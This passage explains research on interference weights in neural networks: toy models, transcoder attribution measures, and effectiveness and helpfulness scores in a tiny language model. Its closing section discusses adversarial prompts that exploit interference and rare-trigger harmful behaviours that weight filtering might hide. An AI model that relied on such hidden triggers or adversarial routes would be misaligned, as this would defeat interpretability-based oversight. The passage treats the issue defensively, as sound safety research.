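Olah and colleagues trace much of their thinking about interference weights to the one-layer model with the Arabic-script latent. In 2023, the researchers who studied that model calculated each latent's output weights, which measure how much one unit of the latent raises or lowers each token's logit. They shifted each latent's weights so that their median was zero.

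In a histogram of the Arabic latent's output weights, most tokens fall in a central group around zero. A smaller group, far to the right, consists of Arabic characters and the fragments the model uses to build them. When the researchers plotted these weights against those of the matching latent in their second model, the Arabic tokens had high weights in both, while the weights in the central group were barely related between the two models. The researchers suggested that the central group was interference, and that both models would do better with those weights at zero but did not have enough space to do this.

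The output weights of the two latents correlated less well than their activations, but this doesn't mean that the models represent Arabic differently, because interference can lower the correlation even when the genuine weights are identical. For example, if 1% of tokens have a genuine weight of 5 in both models, and every weight also includes independent interference with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is only about 0.2. Looking at the outlying tokens separately is more informative.

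The base64 latent is harder to read because its two groups of output weights overlap, so no cutoff separates them cleanly. One reason for the overlap is that base64 strings contain short pieces of text that are also common elsewhere. The token "fr", for example, can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. The model already gives such a token some probability in other contexts, so the token may need only a small increase for base64. An interpreter who kept only the largest weights would discard these genuine connections.

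### Toy networks with known connections

Olah and colleagues reproduced these patterns in networks small enough to check. They reinterpreted the earlier toy network, whose output is $\text{ReLU}(V^\top V f + b)$, as a circuit that should pass every feature on unchanged. Its virtual weights are the entries of $U = V^\top V$. Ideally, $U$ would have ones on the diagonal, which connects each feature to itself, and zeros everywhere else. In the pentagon, the off-diagonal entries are instead the overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81.

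Their first network stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature present in 2% of inputs. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, the 100 on the diagonal should be one and the other 9,900 should be zero, but 20 dimensions are too few for this. If all the diagonal weights are one, the Welch bound from earlier implies that the other weights have a typical size of at least 0.2.

The researchers coloured a histogram of the weights by how much the loss changed when they removed each one. The result resembled the output weights of the Hebrew-script latent in the one-layer language model. In a second network with a different random seed, the diagonal weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first. The researchers had stopped training early because the results then matched the language model better. In fully trained networks, the diagonal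 weights agreed perfectly across seeds, and the interference weights were more structured but still differed.

They needed a less trivial circuit to imitate base64, so they used $\text{ReLU}(Af + c)$, where $A$ is a matrix of chosen connections. They compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and divided the features into eight blocks. Within each block, a tenth of the possible connections were present, so about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights were genuine. The genuine weights and the interference now overlapped in size.

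This result needed carefully chosen settings. Under some other settings, both networks settled on the same arrangement, so comparing them could not separate interference from genuine weights. The researchers found no setting that kept all the properties they wanted when they trained the networks fully. They warn that the note is very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like early experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

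The researchers also used the toy networks to compare two definitions of interference. The first subtracts the ideal weight from the observed one. If the ideal weight is 0.5 and the observed weight is 0.7, then 0.2 is interference. The second removes the whole weight and measures the effect on the loss. If removing the 0.7 increases the loss, the whole weight counts as genuine. The first definition requires estimating the ideal weights, and a network trained without compression might learn connections that the original never had. The second avoids this problem but requires a separate test for every weight, and a dictionary with 10 million latents has about 100 trillion pairs.

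Olah and colleagues therefore tried four ways to pick out genuine weights that take less compute: the weight's size, its average effect, its average effect with strongly active targets counted more, and how often it has any effect. They checked these measures against the change in loss. The measures looked much more promising when the researchers counted the share of the total benefit recovered rather than the number of individual weights, because missing an unimportant connection does little harm.

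### Weighting connections by use

The measures based on average effect come from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use the input to a layer of neurons to predict that layer's output. Transcoder latents can replace the neurons when researchers trace how one feature affects another. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer version, in which a latent can contribute to the predicted output of its own layer and every later one.

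One latent in an 18-layer model leads the model to name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connect it to latents with no clear relation to games. A broader check covered 1,000 latents and about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant share connect latents that were never active together on those tokens. This suggests interference but does not prove it, because these connections might matter on other text.

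Their first remedy, expected residual attribution (ERA), multiplies the virtual weight by the average strength of the source, counting only tokens where the target is active:

$$\text{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(z_t > 0)\, z_s\big]\, U_{st}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(z_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA counts a faint target activation as much as a strong one. Since faint activations often mix several meanings, the researchers also defined a target-weighted version, TWERA:

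$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\, U_{st}.$$

In an invented example, a source feature has strength 5 whenever it fires. A related target feature fires at strength 4 on 0.2% of tokens, and the source also fires on half of those tokens. Two other targets never fire on the same token as the source.

| Target | Virtual weight | Both active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
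| Unrelated | 0.8 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Related | 0.1 | 0.1% of tokens | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Suppressed by the source | −2 | Never | 0 | 0 |

Both measures remove the unrelated target and keep the related one. For the game latent, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated latents and kept another game latent and one for Ultimate Frisbee. But both measures also remove the suppressed target, which the source may be preventing from firing. TWERA can also give a high score to a tiny virtual weight if the two latents are often active together, so a high score may reflect how often they fire together more than how strongly they are connected.

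Another way to reduce interference is to look only at latents active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 two-digit addition problems and kept the latents active on at least ten of them, which left 2,931 in the 18-layer model. Most connections between these latents made sense. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed latents that promote numbers ending in 5.

Attribution graphs show the connections for a single prompt. Each connection is the weight between two latents multiplied by how strongly the source latent activates on that prompt, and only active latents appear. In the 18-layer model's largest transcoder, about 88 of 10 million latents are active on a typical token, so most accidental connections never enter the graph. Olah and colleagues, who include members of the same team, say they studied such graphs mainly to avoid interference weights.

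An attribution graph still includes interference between latents that happen to be active together, because this interference is part of what the model computed on the prompt. The graph shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to a particular token. By default, it also omits latents that other latents have switched off. For example, one circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppresses "can't answer" latents when a question mentions a familiar name. To find out why the model answered such a question, the researchers had to compare it with a question about an unfamiliar name.

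### Every connection in a tiny language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured what individual virtual weights do in a trained one-layer language model with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has no normalisation steps, so multiplying its matrices gives exact virtual weights. They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents to replace the neurons, and kept its reconstruction error as a separate correction.

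Writing out every connection turns the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Each input is one of 4,096 possible tokens at one of 1,024 possible positions in the text.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current input to output tokens | 21 million |
| Current input to latents | 21 million |
| Latents to output tokens | 17 million |
| Earlier inputs to output tokens, through four attention heads | 84 million |
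| Earlier inputs to latents, through four attention heads | 84 million |
| Pairs of inputs that determine where the heads attend | 105 million |

The direct connections from tokens to tokens show why these weights can't all be independent. There are about 16.8 million of these connections, but they come from two matrices with only about 2.1 million numbers in total. The features here are tokens, which are known without training an SAE, so any interference among these connections comes from the language model itself.

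For example, the tokenizer splits the word ACETYLCHOLINE into several tokens, ending in "IN" and "E", so the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse.

The other parts of the model also give their highest scores to wrong tokens. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current input, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the neurons. The model predicts "E" because all three give it a fairly high score. Reading only the strongest connection on each path would therefore not show how the model completes the word.

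### Effect on the output and effect on the loss

Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight a score for *effectiveness*, which estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities. For a weight $U$ from a source with strength $z$ to an output token with probability $p$, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,U^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[z^2\,p(1-p)\big].$$

A weight's effectiveness approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without that weight. Suppose one weight is 2 and leads to a token with a probability of one in a million, while another is 0.5 and leads to a token with a probability of 10%. If both sources are active at strength 1, the second weight is about 5,600 times as effective as the first, although it is a quarter of the size.

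For connections to latents, the researchers calculated what would happen if they removed the connection and the latent crossed its threshold. The score can therefore detect a source that keeps a latent switched off, which ERA and TWERA miss.

Effectiveness does not show whether a change is good or bad. For that, the researchers measured *helpfulness*, the average increase in loss when they remove the weight. For the same kind of output weight, the increase on one token is

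$$\ln\big(1 - p(1 - e^{-zU})\big) + zU\,\mathbf{1}(\text{the token comes next}).$$

Suppose $zU = 0.5$ and the model gives the output token a probability of 20%. Removing the weight would lower that probability to about 13%, which would raise the loss by 0.42 when the token comes next and lower the loss by 0.08 when another token does. The weight therefore helps on average only if the token comes next more than about 16% of the time. The weight from "IN" to "utions" never helps, because "utions" never comes next.

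Effectiveness identifies the useful connections from "IN" much better than size does. The score for "utions" is about a thousandth of the highest scores from the same token. Sorting by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", and the top of the list consists of plausible endings in capital letters.

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its usefulness. A latent for Chinese text has its largest positive weights to an East Asian full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters, and these weights help the model. But a latent for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights make predictions slightly worse. Sorting this latent's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down but still leaves some harmful weights among the useful ones.

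A latent that fires on newlines in computer code has a more misleading set of weights. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the direct and attention paths from position almost cancel. The newline token has a weakly positive connection, while other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights that keep the latent from firing on them. Earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public", switch the latent on through attention. Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts the negative whitespace weights near the top, which helped the researchers work out how the latent operates.

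Across the whole model, the researchers found no sharp boundary between interference and useful connections. They sampled 1,111 weights from all six groups and measured their helpfulness over a billion tokens. The least effective weights barely affected the loss, and those in the middle were some helpful and some harmful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

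### How much interference filtering can remove

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and tested the remaining model on new text.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms. An increase of 0.011 nats means that the model's probability for the correct next token falls by about 1% on average, and an increase of 0.070 means that it falls by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every level.

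The researchers can remove 85% of the expanded model's virtual weights with little harm to its predictions, but this still leaves about 17 times as many connections as the original model had parameters, which is much too many to read. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights reduces the connections to the original number of parameters, but severely damages the predictions.

Filtering by a better score might remove more weights, so the researchers estimated how many weights are useful at all. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average and 12.7% had no effect. The 47.6% should be read cautiously, because measurement error alone would make about half of the weights with no real benefit appear helpful. But tens of percent of the sample still counted as helpful when the researchers included only statistically clear cases. A filter that keeps every helpful weight therefore cannot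 produce a small model.

The result looks better if the filter only has to keep most of the benefit. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates assume that the effects of removing weights are additive, which they probably aren't. Even 2.4% of the weights would be about 8 million connections in a one-layer model.

Turner and colleagues blame the choice of components, which they call the basis. Suppose each of 2,000 tokens that end words makes each of 2,000 tokens that start words more likely. Describing this token by token takes 4 million connections. With one component for "ends a word" and another for "starts a word", the same rule takes only 4,001 connections, with 2,000 into the first component, one between the two, and 2,000 out of the second. A filter for interference should not remove any of the 4 million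 token connections, because they are all useful.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers have not yet found a basis that makes their model small. They note that several of their transcoder's latents respond to more than one thing, and that the attention heads probably do too. The language model was still improving when training stopped after about 98 million tokens, so further training might change how much interference it has.

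Some researchers change the model instead. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. On simple Python tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit, which determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. However, these models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues have only preliminary results for using them to explain existing models.

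In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) look for structure in the parameters themselves. Turner and colleagues expect interference in parameter-based methods too, because the components these methods find still pass information through the residual stream.

### Reading connections in practice

A latent's largest virtual weights may not show what it does. For connections to output tokens, the effectiveness formula is a better starting point. It needs only the source's strength and the output probabilities, and one run over ordinary text can supply both for every pair. In a model with several layers, the formula covers only the direct path to the output, so a latent that acts mainly through later layers may appear unimportant.

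Effectiveness takes much more computation for connections between latents in a large model. ERA and TWERA are practical substitutes, but researchers should check large negative weights separately. If a source seems to suppress a target, they can remove the source's contribution on real text and see whether the target activates.

When global weights remain confusing, an attribution graph for a particular prompt is easier to read. The graph explains only that prompt, so a general rule needs to be checked on others. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 20 prompts by removing latents and measuring the effects on other latents. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each connection still needs to be tested.

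The effect on the loss is worth measuring for the few connections that matter most to an explanation. The test needs a lot of text because a single weight usually improves predictions on some tokens and worsens them on others. A connection that improves predictions overall probably belongs in an explanation of what the model has learned, but one that worsens them may still be needed to explain a particular mistake.

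### Whether safety work can ignore interference weights

Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less there than genuine ones. Training does not favour connections that raise the loss or leave it unchanged, so studying them should add little to our understanding of what the model has learned to do. But the researchers are not fully convinced, and they say that the claim needs serious scrutiny. They suggest that the possibility of a global analysis of a model's weights may depend on this claim, since such an analysis requires ignoring most connections.

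The results from the tiny model give this view some support. In the random sample of weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. But Turner and colleagues measured both on the kind of text the model was trained on. An attacker can choose very different text, and interference is one proposed cause of adversarial examples. Two features that never appear together in training may have a large virtual weight between them, and an attacker can write a prompt that contains both.

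Averages over ordinary text can also hide a useful connection that is very rarely active. Suppose a connection changes the output by 0.1 nats, but only on one token in a billion. Its average effectiveness is $10^{-10}$, just below the threshold at which Turner and colleagues removed 70% of the weights. They estimated effectiveness from about 537 million tokens, so they would probably never have seen this connection active. If it were part of a harmful behaviour with a rare trigger, the filter would remove it along with the interference.

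A model with some connections filtered out can match the original on ordinary text even if the missing connections matter for safety. Running both models on adversarial prompts and suspected triggers would test for this. Where their outputs differ, an interpreter should restore the removed connections before explaining the behaviour.
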